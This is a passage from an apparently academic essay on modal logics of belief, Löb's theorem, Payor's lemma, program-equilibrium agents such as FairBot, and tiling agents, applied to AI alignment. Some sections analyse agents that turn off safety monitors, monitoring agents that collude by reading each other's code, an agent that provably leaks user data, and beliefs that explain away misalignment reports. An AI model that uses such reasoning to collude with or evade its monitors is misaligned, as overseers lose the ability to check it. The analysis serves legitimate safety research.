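Ahrenbach considers accepting Löb's theorem and dropping T or D. The result would be what Smullyan called a modest reasoner, who is confident that a belief is accurate only when they hold it. Ahrenbach rejects both options and drops axiom 4 instead. Without T, an agent could know something false, and he says he is not prepared to defend such a break with philosophical tradition. Without D, he argues, a logic of belief no longer sets a standard for correct reasoning and only describes the psychology of agents who sometimes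 contradict themselves.

His two replacement logics have most of their axioms in common. With ■ for knowledge and □ for belief, both contain K and T for ■, K and D for □, the axiom ■p → □p, and necessitation. Neither has axiom 4 or axiom 5 for either operator. (Ahrenbach leaves out axiom 5 for belief because it would bring axiom 4 back.) They differ in the condition they place on belief:

- *Reasonable* belief: □p → ¬□¬■p, his replacement for Stalnaker's axiom.
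- *Supported* belief: □p → ¬■¬■p. The system believes p only if it does not *know* that it fails to know p.

Reasonable belief implies supported belief, because the system believes whatever it knows. The difference matters for a system that is supposed to be modest about itself, because only supported belief, the weaker condition, lets it believe that it is aligned and also believe that it does not know this.

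To show that his logics are safe, Ahrenbach gives possible-worlds models in which axiom 4 and Löb's theorem fail for belief. The model for Löb's theorem is the earlier two-world model, where A is false at both worlds and the system would trust a belief in A but doesn't have one. However, this model also satisfies all the axioms of KD45, which Ahrenbach says crashes, so the model isn't enough to show that a logic is safe. It contains no sentence like ψ, so it doesn't show what happens when there is one.

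### Does an operator avoid the problem?

Plain KD45 and plain S5 are both consistent. Their formulas are finite strings built from atoms, with no code numbers and no way to describe a substitution. KD45 cannot prove ψ ↔ (□ψ → ⊥) for any formula ψ, because that would make it inconsistent, and the two-world model shows that it is consistent. So Ahrenbach's claim, stated precisely, is that KD45 *with self-referential sentences added* is inconsistent. He anticipates the objection that his opponents' logics contain no such sentences, and answers that a logic without them is unsuitable for humanlike agents.

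Researchers disagree about whether to add them, which is part of an older dispute about whether to express belief with an operator or a predicate. The box is an operator, which attaches to a sentence. In the predicate "the system believes x", x is the code or name of a sentence. Because a predicate can take a variable, one can make claims about everything an agent believes, as Bolander points out in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*. His examples include a user who believes that a system utters only what it believes, a claim that any account of honest AI should be able to express. An ordinary modal operator cannot express it, because the box has to be followed by a particular formula.

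The diagonal lemma applies when knowledge and belief are expressed as predicates in a language with arithmetic. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that natural axioms for knowledge then become inconsistent, and many researchers took this as a reason to prefer operators. Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, disagreed, arguing that operators are no safer once the language has self-reference. The proof in *Languages with Self Reference II* keeps the operator of S5 and adds a substitution function and a truth predicate, which is restricted so that it causes no paradox on its own. Substitution can then produce a sentence stating that the system does not know that very sentence to be true. With this sentence, T, K and necessitation yield a contradiction.

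KD45 and S5 are consistent because they can express little, and using □ does not in itself prevent contradictions. Someone who wants to reason only about A, □A and □□A can keep the plain logic. But a system that uses the logic as its own theory and can also manipulate text will be able to form the sentences that lead to contradictions.

### Harmless self-reference

Ahrenbach has a second reply to anyone who would exclude self-reference, which is that epistemic logicians already accept it. Game theorists routinely use common knowledge, and one can define it by a sentence that refers to itself. If Cp means that p is common knowledge, then

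> Cp ↔ (p ∧ everyone knows Cp).

However, Cp occurs *positively* on the right, meaning that no negation applies to it. In Löb's sentence, ψ ↔ (□ψ → A), the ψ on the right occurs *negatively*, because the conditional is equivalent to "either not □ψ, or A".

A model with one world, accessible from itself, shows why the difference matters. In this model, □φ has the same truth value as φ for every sentence φ, and both S5 and KD45 hold. We can satisfy the equation for common knowledge by giving Cp the same value as p. Löb's equation becomes ψ ↔ (ψ → A). If A is true, ψ can be true. If A is false, the equation reduces to ψ ↔ ¬ψ, which no truth value satisfies. Adding ψ to this model therefore rules out the misaligned system, although nothing in ψ bears on whether a system is aligned.

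A defender of S5 can therefore accept common knowledge and still reject Löb's sentence. This weakens Ahrenbach's second reply, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He also observes that people understand "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", where the self-reference is negative.

Bolander proves a general result about positive and negative occurrences, though he doesn't discuss common knowledge. He starts from the very strong assumption that the agent believes a sentence exactly when it is true. This is consistent as long as one applies it only to sentences in which "believes x", with a variable x, either occurs positively or is restricted to a class of safe sentences. His closing example shows that these restrictions can't be loosened much. If we read one of his predicates as "the system utters x", the example is the sentence "The system utters something that it does not believe".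 Suppose this is the only sentence the system utters. Then it is true exactly when the system does not believe it, and so, by the assumption, exactly when it is false.

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque restricted the axioms to sentences in which "believes" always applies to a particular formula and never to a bare variable. They proved that the usual axioms for knowledge and for belief are then consistent, even in a language that contains self-referential sentences. Bolander later proved this in a new way. If A is an atom, every formula so far about belief in A meets the restriction. But if alignment includes honesty, and we define honesty as "for every x, if the system utters x, then it believes x", then A itself does not meet it.

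### The paradox of the knower

The strongest of these objections concerns Ahrenbach's knowledge operator and uses a simpler sentence than Löb's. Let δ be "the system does not know this sentence", so that δ ↔ ¬■δ.

1. By axiom T, ■δ → δ.
2. But δ implies ¬■δ, so ■δ → ¬■δ. A sentence that implies its own negation is false, so ¬■δ.
3. This is equivalent to δ, so we have proved δ.
4. By necessitation, ■δ, which contradicts step 2.

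We used T and necessitation but not axiom 4. Both of Ahrenbach's logics have T and necessitation for knowledge, so both are inconsistent as soon as δ is available. He has no grounds for excluding δ, since he says that one can write such sentences with the knowledge operator as easily as with the belief operator. With δ, his logics also crash by his own definition, because an inconsistent logic proves every formula, including Löb's theorem for knowledge, and axiom T makes the accessibility relation reflexive.

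The argument is much older than the logics it refutes. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* traces the paradox of the knower to *A paradox regained* (1960), by David Kaplan and Richard Montague, and cites Montague's 1963 paper for the corresponding result about necessity. *Languages with Self Reference II* states Montague's theorem for knowledge and notes that the theorem does not need K or axiom 5. Ahrenbach's bibliography includes neither of Montague's papers, and Perlis and Bolander both wrote long before him, so they could not discuss his logics. But applying the theorem to his logics only requires looking up two lines in his tables of axioms.

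Weakening necessitation so that the system knows the theorems of arithmetic, but not everything the logic proves, isn't enough to avoid inconsistency. The version of Montague's theorem that Bolander gives assumes T and K, and also that the system knows arithmetic and every instance of T. The system then knows everything used to prove δ, so by K it knows δ. Blocking the proof while keeping T means supposing that the system doesn't know some instance of T, or fails to draw an inference from what it knows. *The Unprovability of Consistency* similarly concludes that, with classical logic and T, the only way to avoid inconsistency is to deny that one can come to know δ by working through its proof.

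This is less odd than it sounds if T belongs to the developer's theory rather than the system's. Suppose the system believes exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic. These are all true, so every instance of □p → p is true, and a developer who reasons in set theory can prove it. The system can prove only the instances for which it also proves p. *Languages with Self Reference II* builds on this idea with a theory in which an agent's beliefs are what the theory proves and its knowledge is those beliefs that are true, again under a restricted notion of truth. Axiom T then holds for knowledge, and the theory is consistent, but necessitation fails. For a sentence b equivalent to "the agent does not believe b", the theory proves "b or not b" but does not prove that the agent *knows* "b or not b".

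### Belief without axiom 4

Ahrenbach's belief operator is less problematic than his knowledge operator. On its own, it has K, D and necessitation, which are consistent even with self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach does not show this, but we can by building the system's beliefs in stages. At stage 0 it believes nothing. At every later stage it believes exactly the sentences that were true at the stage before. The sentence "the system believes p" is true at a stage if p is one of the system's beliefs at that stage.

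From stage 1 onwards, the system's beliefs are all the truths of a single situation. They are therefore closed under inference and never include both a sentence and its negation, so K and D hold. If a sentence is true from some stage onwards, the system believes it from the next stage onwards, so necessitation preserves the property of being true from some stage onwards. Arithmetic and the equivalences from the diagonal lemma are true at every stage. Every theorem is therefore true from some stage onwards, and since a contradiction is never true, no contradiction is a theorem.

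Let γ be the sentence "the system does not believe this sentence". At stage 0 the system has no beliefs, so γ is true. At stage 1 the system believes γ, which makes γ false, and at stage 2 the system no longer believes γ. Axiom 4 fails at stage 1, where the system believes γ but also believes that it does not believe γ, because its beliefs about its own beliefs are one stage out of date.

*Languages with Self Reference II* gives a more everyday example of the same lag. An agent has exactly two beliefs and notices this. Once it believes "I have exactly two beliefs", it has three. Perlis suspects that paradoxes arise because standard theories represent such a process as one timeless set of beliefs.

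Suppose the system is misaligned throughout, so that A is false at every stage. Then it never believes A. But □A → A is true at every stage, so the system believes that conditional from stage 1 onward. By giving up axiom 4, a system can therefore accept that its judgement of its own alignment would be correct without having to conclude that it is aligned. Löb's theorem rules out this combination for provability. This is the best argument for Ahrenbach's approach, although it requires separating his belief operator from his inconsistent knowledge operator.

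We can't add much to these three axioms. Adding axiom 5, for example, makes the logic inconsistent. If the system does not believe γ, then by axiom 5 it believes that it does not believe γ. Not believing γ is equivalent to γ, so by K the system believes γ. It therefore believes γ in any case. But then γ is provably false, so by necessitation the system also believes ¬γ, which violates D. KD45 would therefore be inconsistent even without axiom 4.

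Nor can the system trust all its beliefs, and this result goes back to Richmond Thomason. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) describes Thomason's 1980 paper as the counterpart for idealised belief of Montague's result. In the version that *Languages with Self Reference II* reports, an agent believes arithmetic and the truths of logic, satisfies K and axiom 4, and believes □p → p for every p. Such an agent believes every sentence. Apply this to γ:

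1. The agent believes □γ → γ. It also believes that γ implies ¬□γ, so it believes ¬□γ.
2. This is equivalent to γ, so the agent believes γ.
3. By axiom 4, the agent believes □γ. It now believes both □γ and ¬□γ, and by K everything else.

Dropping axiom 4 does not help if the system has necessitation, since steps 1 and 2 prove □γ and necessitation then gives □□γ. A consistent system can trust its belief in A, but it cannot extend that trust to every sentence. KD45 is also inconsistent in this setting, because in it trust holds for every sentence.

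The designer may also have no choice about axiom 4. *The Unprovability of Consistency* considers a reasoner whose beliefs are stored as a list that a computer can check and are consistent with Peano arithmetic. Let □p mean that p follows in Peano arithmetic from sentences on the list. If we define the list in arithmetic, this box satisfies necessitation, K and axiom 4, whatever the stored sentences are about, so Löb's theorem applies. The chapter draws the strange consequence that "1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from my mathematical beliefs" can follow from those beliefs only if 1 + 1 = 3 also follows from them. Replacing 1 + 1 = 3 with A, such a system is committed to "my beliefs do not imply that I am aligned" only if its beliefs do imply that it is aligned. On the implicit reading of belief, then, Ahrenbach's repair isn't available for a system that has Peano arithmetic and stores its beliefs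 in such a list.

### Which combinations survive

The table assumes that the language contains self-referential sentences and, except in its last row, that the axioms apply to them.

| Reading | Principles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | T and necessitation, as in S4, S5 and both of Ahrenbach's logics | Inconsistent |
| Knowledge | T and K, for a system that knows arithmetic and every instance of T | Inconsistent |
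| Knowledge | T without necessitation | Consistent, but the system cannot know every instance of T |
| Belief | K, 4 and necessitation, as in GL | Consistent. The system trusts its belief in A only if it believes A |
| Belief | K, D, 4 and necessitation, as in KD45 | Inconsistent |
| Belief | K, D, 5 and necessitation | Inconsistent |
| Belief | K, 5 and necessitation, without D | Consistent, but the system believes every sentence |
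| Belief | K, D, necessitation and trust in every belief | Inconsistent |
| Belief | K, D and necessitation | Consistent. The system can trust its belief in A without believing A |
| Either | The usual axioms, applied only where "believes" or "knows" is followed by a particular formula | Consistent |

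## Working out what follows when belief and alignment depend on each other

In most of the examples so far, the system's alignment did not depend on what it believed about its alignment, but a designer can create such a dependence. For example, an agent's alignment might depend only on whether it keeps a safety monitor running while it works, so that A means "this agent keeps the monitor on". The agent searches for proofs about its own future conduct and uses what it finds to decide whether to keep the monitor on. Whether A is true then depends on what the agent can prove about A, which in turn depends on how the agent decides.

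Suppose the agent keeps the monitor on exactly when it proves that it will, so that A ↔ □A. If the box means "the agent's theory proves", it follows in GL that the agent keeps the monitor on. GL rules out the alternative, in which the agent finds no proof and turns the monitor off, even though both outcomes look coherent.

### Computing the answer level by level

Number the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. The connectives work as usual at each level, and

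> □p is true at a level exactly when p is true at every lower level.

A level is a possible world from which only the lower levels are accessible. Level 0 has nothing below it, so □p is true there for every p, including ⊥. Level 0 represents the case where the theory is inconsistent. □⊥ is false at every level from 1 upwards.

In the design A ↔ ¬□A, □A is true at level 0, so A is false there. At every higher level, □A is false because A is false at level 0, so A is true.

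We assume that the theory is sound. It then proves A exactly when A is true at every level. The value of A also eventually stops changing, and its final value is its actual truth value. So this agent keeps the monitor on, but its theory can't prove that it does.

The method works because A appears only under a box on the right-hand side. The value of A at each level then depends only on lower levels, so only one value is possible. When A appears outside a box, the equation can have no solution, as in A ↔ ¬A, or more than one, as in A ↔ A. The definition of goodness had more than one solution for the chocolate program that accepts only copies of itself. If we require a *proof* that the copy is good, the definition becomes G ↔ □G, whose only solution is that the program is good.

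*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) cites two general theorems from the logician Per Lindström. If a sentence p occurs only under boxes in a formula, the equation setting p equivalent to the formula has a solution that does not mention p, and any two solutions are provably equivalent.

The levels resemble the stages we used to show that belief without axiom 4 is consistent. In those stages, the sentence "the system does not believe this sentence" kept changing its truth value, but here a sentence that fails at level 0 never becomes provable at a higher level, so the truth value settles.

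### Four designs

| Design | When the agent keeps the monitor on | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Result, if the theory is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ↔ □A | Exactly when it proves that it will keep it on | true | true | true | Aligned, and the theory proves it |
| A ↔ ¬□A | Unless it proves that it will keep it on | false | true | true | Aligned, but the theory cannot prove it |
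| A ↔ □¬A | Exactly when it proves that it will turn it off | true | false | false | Misaligned, but the theory cannot prove it |
| A ↔ ¬□¬A | Unless it proves that it will turn it off | false | false | false | Misaligned, and the theory proves it |

In the first design, A is the sentence Henkin asked about in 1952. In the second, A is Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that the agent's theory is consistent. This agent would stop monitoring itself if it had a proof that it was aligned, and it is aligned only because no such proof exists. A developer who adds the axiom that the agent's theory is consistent can prove that the agent is aligned. In the third design, A is equivalent to □⊥, so the agent keeps the monitor on only if its theory is inconsistent.

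The agent in the fourth design provably turns the monitor off, even though its default is to keep it on. It turns the monitor off if and only if it finds a proof that it will do so, which gives ¬A ↔ □¬A. This is the first design with ¬A in place of A, so the same argument applies. A designer who uses rules of this kind has to look at which action a proof triggers, because the default action is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

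These designs are only illustrations, and a real system's alignment also depends on facts that its beliefs do not affect. To include such a fact, let q be "the monitor's code has no bugs", let A mean "the agent is effectively monitored", and suppose A ↔ (q ∧ □A). The solution is q ∧ □q, which means the agent is effectively monitored exactly when the code has no bugs and the theory proves that it has none. This solution does not refer to A, and the agent needs ordinary evidence about the code. If we replace "and" with "or", giving A ↔ (q ∨ □A), the theory proves A whether or not q is true. A proof about oneself can replace evidence only when the proof is enough to make its conclusion true, as it is in this second equation.

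The equation for ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem also has a simple solution. In GL, ψ is equivalent to □A → A, which is the formula for reliability.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues used the first design to make programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the version Barasz and colleagues studied, the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing.

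Earlier authors had proposed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Such programs defect against each other if they differ in any detail, such as how they number formulas. Two programs that each simulate their opponent would go on simulating each other forever.

FairBot cooperates exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let c be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". Then c ↔ □c, so FairBot cooperates. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different ways. Let c and d be the statements that the first and the second cooperate:

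1. By their definitions, □d → c and □c → d.
2. If the theory proves c ∧ d, it proves each of them, so □(c ∧ d) → (c ∧ d).
3. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves c ∧ d.

Barasz and colleagues credit the original result to Vladimir Slepnev. They note that two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in theories that contradict each other, as long as the theories share a part in which the argument can be carried out.

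If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. However, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, even though it would do better by defecting. The paper's improved program, PrudentBot, therefore cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent would cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

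This second proof needs a theory stronger than Peano arithmetic. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if Peano arithmetic proves the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. So PrudentBot searches for the second proof in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It then cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

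FairBot and PrudentBot are *modal agents*, which means that a formula describes each agent's action and every statement in it about the opponent's actions lies under a box. The equations for a match between two modal agents therefore have a unique solution, and the authors wrote a program that computes it. They also prove that a modal agent that checks only how its opponent behaves towards it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. To do both, it needs something like PrudentBot's second test.

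Barasz and colleagues do not discuss alignment. They warn that their setup is artificial because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps impossibly long computations. They think the theorems show that this kind of cooperation is possible but leave open whether it is practical.

### Searches with a limit

In GL, □p means that a proof of *some* length exists, but no real program can search through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed, and uses it to derive cooperation between bounded programs whose code need not be identical. Löb's argument avoids an endless regress of proofs about each other's proofs, so a finite search is enough.

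Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, make the bounded setting fully explicit. Their proof system is Peano arithmetic with names for the two actions, and they measure a proof's length in symbols. They formalised the theory in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but the checker accepts only valid proofs. Readers still have to judge whether the definitions, which the human authors designed, capture the intended game.

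Their programs include DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a bounded FairBot, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When the programs can search long enough proofs, two DupocBots cooperate with each other and two CupodBots defect. The two programs are bounded versions of the first and fourth designs.

The two results mirror each other because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The same exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues use this symmetry to settle an open problem about what happens when the two programs meet. A program and its mirror image must choose opposite actions against each other, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, at every search limit.

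The second design changes more when the search has a limit. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that defects against itself unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the proof would have established a falsehood, which is impossible in a sound system. It therefore finds none and defects. "This program defects" is true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. It does have a longer proof, which consists of checking all the finitely many proofs within the limit.

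This means our agent keeps the monitor on but cannot prove, within its own limit, that it does. An auditor with a higher limit can prove it. In GL the agent could never have such a proof, whereas here it only lacks the resources to find one. Nobody knows in general how much longer the auditor's proof has to be. Some matches in the paper have no settled outcome for a related reason. One program cooperates only because its search failed, and the other has to prove that failure within the same limit.

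### Payor's lemma

James Payor, a researcher who works on AI and formal verification, was dissatisfied with Löb's theorem as a model of how the players make a choice. FairBot cooperates when it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Payor wanted a program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponents *would* cooperate if it did. His approach uses a lemma that Critch published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023):

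> If a logic proves □(□A → A) → A, it proves A.

The formula □(□A → A) means that the agent trusts its belief in A, so we assume that this trust makes A true. Our agent therefore keeps the monitor on whenever it trusts its own belief that it will.

| Line | The logic proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → (□A → A) | tautology |
| 2 | □A → □(□A → A) | necessitation and K, line 1 |
| 3 | □(□A → A) → A | the assumption |
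| 4 | □A → A | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□A → A) | necessitation, line 4 |
| 6 | A | lines 3 and 5 |

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch explains each step in words, using a group of people who may or may not cooperate. The same explanation works for a single agent. If the agent believes A, it trusts that belief (line 2). That trust is enough to make it keep the monitor on, so believing A is also enough, which makes the belief reliable (line 4). The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so it trusts its belief (line 5) and therefore keeps the monitor on.

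The proof uses K and necessitation, but doesn't need axiom 4 or an extra sentence like ψ. It therefore works in every normal modal logic (any logic with K and necessitation), as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out. The self-reference is now in the agent's design instead of the proof, because what the agent does has to depend on its beliefs about what it does.

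One commenter on Critch's post uses possible worlds to prove A for a design in which A ↔ □(□A → A). Suppose A is false at some world u. Then □(□A → A) is also false at u, so some world v accessible from u has □A true and A false. Since A is false at v, by the same reasoning A is false at some world w accessible from v. But □A is true at v, so A must be true at w, which is a contradiction. The proof holds for any accessibility relation.

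### Löb and Payor compared

| | Löb's theorem | Payor's lemma |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must arrange | Belief in A makes A true: □A → A | Trust in that belief makes A true: □(□A → A) → A |
| What the logic must contain | K, axiom 4, necessitation and a sentence like ψ | K and necessitation |
| Conclusion | A | A |

Line 4 of Payor's proof derives Löb's assumption from Payor's. Payor's lemma therefore assumes more about the system's design than Löb's theorem does, but it can be proved in a weaker logic. In GL, the two assumptions are equivalent because trust and belief are equivalent.

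The difference matters when beliefs don't satisfy axiom 4. Löb's theorem fails for the misaligned system whose beliefs we built in stages. Payor's lemma still holds for that system because the lemma's assumption is false. The system comes to trust its belief in A but remains misaligned.

In plain KD45, by contrast, Payor's lemma adds almost nothing, because trust is already a theorem and A therefore follows from the assumption in one step.

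In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski takes the two results to suggest different design strategies. The one based on Löb is to make good beliefs imply reality, and the one based on Payor is to make *trust* in something good imply reality. He objects that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because it can depend on which theory each agent uses, although this shouldn't matter to someone who is confident that both theories are sound. *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, attributes interest in the lemma to its simplicity and the hope of a version for probabilities.

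Critch applies Payor's lemma to groups. Consider three agents, each with its own theory. Let E be "everyone cooperates", and read □ as "all three theories prove". Suppose each agent cooperates if its own theory proves □E → E, which means that if all three theories prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. If □(□E → E) is true, each agent has the proof it requires, so E is true. By Payor's lemma, the agents provably cooperate. Critch estimates that this argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

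A reader commented on that post that these agents would also cooperate if they proved that no proof of E exists, since a conditional with a false "if" part is true. An agent that cooperates for that reason seems badly designed. The reply in the discussion is that this never happens, because by Löb's theorem no consistent theory can prove that it has no proof of E. However, this reply relies on axiom 4, which Payor's lemma was supposed to make unnecessary.

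The same dependence appears in a rule for two agents from that discussion. Let c be "I cooperate" and d "my opponent cooperates", and let the agent follow c ↔ □(□c → d). Another commenter proves that nobody can exploit this agent. Since c is equivalent to a sentence that begins with a box, axiom 4 gives c → □c and then c → □□c. By the rule, c also implies □(□c → d), so K gives c → □d. The agent therefore cooperates only if its theory proves that the opponent cooperates.

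Without axiom 4, this guarantee fails. Against an opponent that always defects, the rule becomes c ↔ □¬□c, so the agent cooperates when it believes that it does not believe it will cooperate. If we build its beliefs in stages again, c is false at stage 0, true at stages 1 and 2, false at stages 3 and 4, and keeps switching every two stages. The agent therefore cooperates with a defector at half of the stages. The proof that this agent is safe from exploitation needs axiom 4, even though Payor's lemma does not.

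### When the belief is about something bad

Neither theorem requires A to be good. Let h be "this agent leaks its users' data", and suppose the agent leaks the data exactly when it proves that it will. Then h ↔ □h, and the agent provably leaks the data.

A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* calls this "harmful fatalism" and argues that an agent should make a belief come true only if it endorses the content of that belief. For a bad x, the commenter considers the opposite rule, □x → ¬x, under which an agent that proves it will do x does not do it. As the commenter admits, this keeps the agent from believing x but does not prevent x. For example, in our second design, where h ↔ ¬□h, the agent obeys the rule but still leaks the data as long as its theory is consistent. A designer who wants to prevent the leak could instead use ¬h ↔ □¬h, so that the agent refrains exactly when it proves that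 it will refrain.

The same commenter compares Payor's lemma to an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay for a project only if enough others promise too. Such a contract makes joining easier, but each person still has to judge whether the project is worth funding.

Duclaux and colleagues consider a case in which cooperation is dangerous. Two AI agents are supposed to check each other's work, and mutual cooperation means that neither reports the other. The researchers simulated populations drawn from eight programs, varying how much each program could learn about its opponent. More information generally led to more cooperation, except in narrow ranges where the programs knew little about each other. Because the programs were written by hand for a single game, the results are evidence about the mechanism but only weak evidence about trained agents. Still, if two monitoring agents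 could read each other's code, they might be able to collude in the way that two FairBots cooperate.

Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, consider a policy that decides whether to endorse claims such as "this model is safe". They conclude that if the policy proves "if I endorse this claim, it is true", it will endorse the claim. They worry that an attacker could therefore choose a risky claim that becomes true once the policy endorses it.

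The conclusion about the policy is Löb's theorem, so it is correct under the paper's assumptions, but the paper's proof is invalid. It derives the tautology "if the policy endorses the claim, it endorses the claim" and infers that the policy does endorse the claim. By that reasoning, every policy would endorse every claim. A standard proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence like ψ, which is missing from this one.

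Their warning about attackers also needs the premise that the policy can *prove* that endorsing the claim would make it true, even if endorsing it would in fact do so. "This model is safe" will rarely meet this condition, since endorsing the claim does not change the model. The claim "this request has permission" is more dangerous, because the policy's endorsement may itself grant the permission. The policy is then right that the request has permission, and the harm comes from granting it.

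Alpay and Alakkad recommend that policies require independent justification for the claims they endorse. This would stop the attack but also prevent two FairBots from cooperating, because neither has an independent reason to expect the other to cooperate. The requirement makes most sense for claims like "this model is safe", whose truth should not depend on whether anyone endorses them.

A system can also protect a belief by changing what would make it true. In *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, Pavlovic and Pavlovic combine self-reference with rules for updating beliefs. They distinguish two ways to make a theory and the world it describes agree. Scientists change the theory so that it proves more truths, while a dealer may make a false claim to close a deal and then make the claim true. They construct belief states that already explain every change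 the system could observe, so no observation refutes them. If "I am aligned" were such a belief, the system could explain away any report of misalignment, for example by reinterpreting "aligned". Pavlovic and Pavlovic expect bots to converge on such beliefs, but the existence of these beliefs does not by itself show how often learning would produce them.

Reading the box as provability also makes self-fulfilling beliefs look more predictable than they are under other readings. In GL, A ↔ □A has one solution, in which the system is aligned. In plain KD45, where the box stands for belief, the equation does not settle whether the system is aligned. In the earlier one-world model, □A always has the same truth value as A, so the equation holds if the system is aligned and believes it is, and also if it is misaligned and believes it is misaligned. If a system's beliefs about itself come from its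 training data instead of from proofs, the data could determine which of the two cases it ends up in.

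## Proving that a successor or a future self can be trusted

An agent that acts only on proofs must prove that an action is safe before taking it. This includes handing over its decisions to a successor that works in the same way. It also includes simply carrying on, since the agent's future self is a successor with the same code. In the simplest design, the agent has to reject a successor with its own axioms and standards, even though that successor ought to be the easiest to approve.

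*Seeking Collaborators* defines a set of properties as *tiling* if its presence in both an agent and its successor guarantees that no self-modification will change it. The simplest form of deciding by proof does not tile. Researchers have proposed several repairs, but each involves a tradeoff.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a parent agent that considers building a child to pursue some goal. Both use the same theory. For each action b open to the child, let S(b) be "if the child does b, this either achieves the goal or changes nothing". The parent can read the child's code, so it can prove

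> if the child does b, then □S(b).

To approve the child, it has to prove

> if the child does b, then S(b).

The missing step is □S(b) → S(b), and the parent needs it for every b the child might choose. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves this conditional only for actions it already proves safe. Even if b is obviously disastrous and the parent can prove that S(b) is false, it still has to prove that the child will never find a proof of S(b) before it can conclude that the child won't do b. That amounts to proving that their shared theory is consistent, which the parent can't do if the theory is consistent.

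If the parent knew which action the child would take, it could avoid the problem by trying to prove that action safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff exclude this solution by requiring the parent to reason about the child's actions only in general terms, because a parent that can predict everything its child will do gains little by building a cleverer child. The obstacle therefore concerns trust in proofs that nobody has found yet. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines trust in this setting as the ability to prove that any later agent's conclusions will be true.

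We can restate the obstacle as a problem about a system's belief in its own alignment. Let A be "every action this system takes is safe", and suppose the system's code prevents it from acting without a proof that the action is safe. If the system's theory is sound, A is true, and a developer with a stronger theory can prove A. The system can prove that each of its actions will come with a proof of safety, but it can't infer A from this.

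### Payor's chocolate program

Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* is about the chocolate programs used earlier to define alignment with a condition on successors. As before, G(X) means that X is good: no chain of accepted successors starting from X leads to a program that refuses chocolate. X is therefore good exactly when it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts is good.

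Bot 1 accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y as a successor exactly when □G(Y). If the theory is sound, Bot 1 is good. To find out whether it accepts a copy of itself, we apply the definition of G to Bot 1:

> G(Bot 1) ↔ for every Y, □G(Y) → G(Y).

Now let Y be a program that always refuses chocolate. The theory proves that G(Y) is false, so for this Y the conditional becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which states that the theory is consistent. A consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so Bot 1 rejects its copy.

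Payor changes the definition of "good". Let G⁺(X) mean that X accepts chocolate and that, for every successor Y that X accepts, □G⁺(Y). In words, each successor it accepts is provably good, in this same sense. Bot 2 accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y exactly when □G⁺(Y). Then

> G⁺(Bot 2) ↔ for every Y, □G⁺(Y) → □G⁺(Y).

The right-hand side is a tautology, so the theory proves G⁺(Bot 2), and Bot 2 accepts its copy.

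The new definition refers to itself only under a box, so it has a solution, and all its solutions are provably equivalent. A commenter had expected Bot 2 to reject variants built from a different solution, but withdrew the objection because of this equivalence.

If the theory is sound, G⁺ is as good a guarantee as G, because each program in the chain is provably good in the new sense and therefore accepts chocolate. But each step along the chain removes a box, so Bot 2 can't carry out this argument itself. It can prove that every successor it accepts will come with a proof, but not that they will all accept chocolate.

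Payor doesn't claim the idea is new and links to someone who suggested it 13 years earlier. Bot 2 is program X from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* in different notation. X requires a proof that Y accepts chocolate and that Y accepts only successors that X would accept. Replacing "X would accept" with its definition gives the equation for G⁺.

The table shows which candidates each program accepts, assuming the theory is sound. Bot 3 accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y when the theory proves that a *proof* of G⁺(Y) exists (in symbols, □□G⁺(Y)).

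| Candidate successor | Is it good? | Does Bot 1 accept it? | Does Bot 2 accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses chocolate | no | no | no |
| Always accepts chocolate, never accepts a successor | yes | yes | yes |
| Bot 1 | yes | no | yes |
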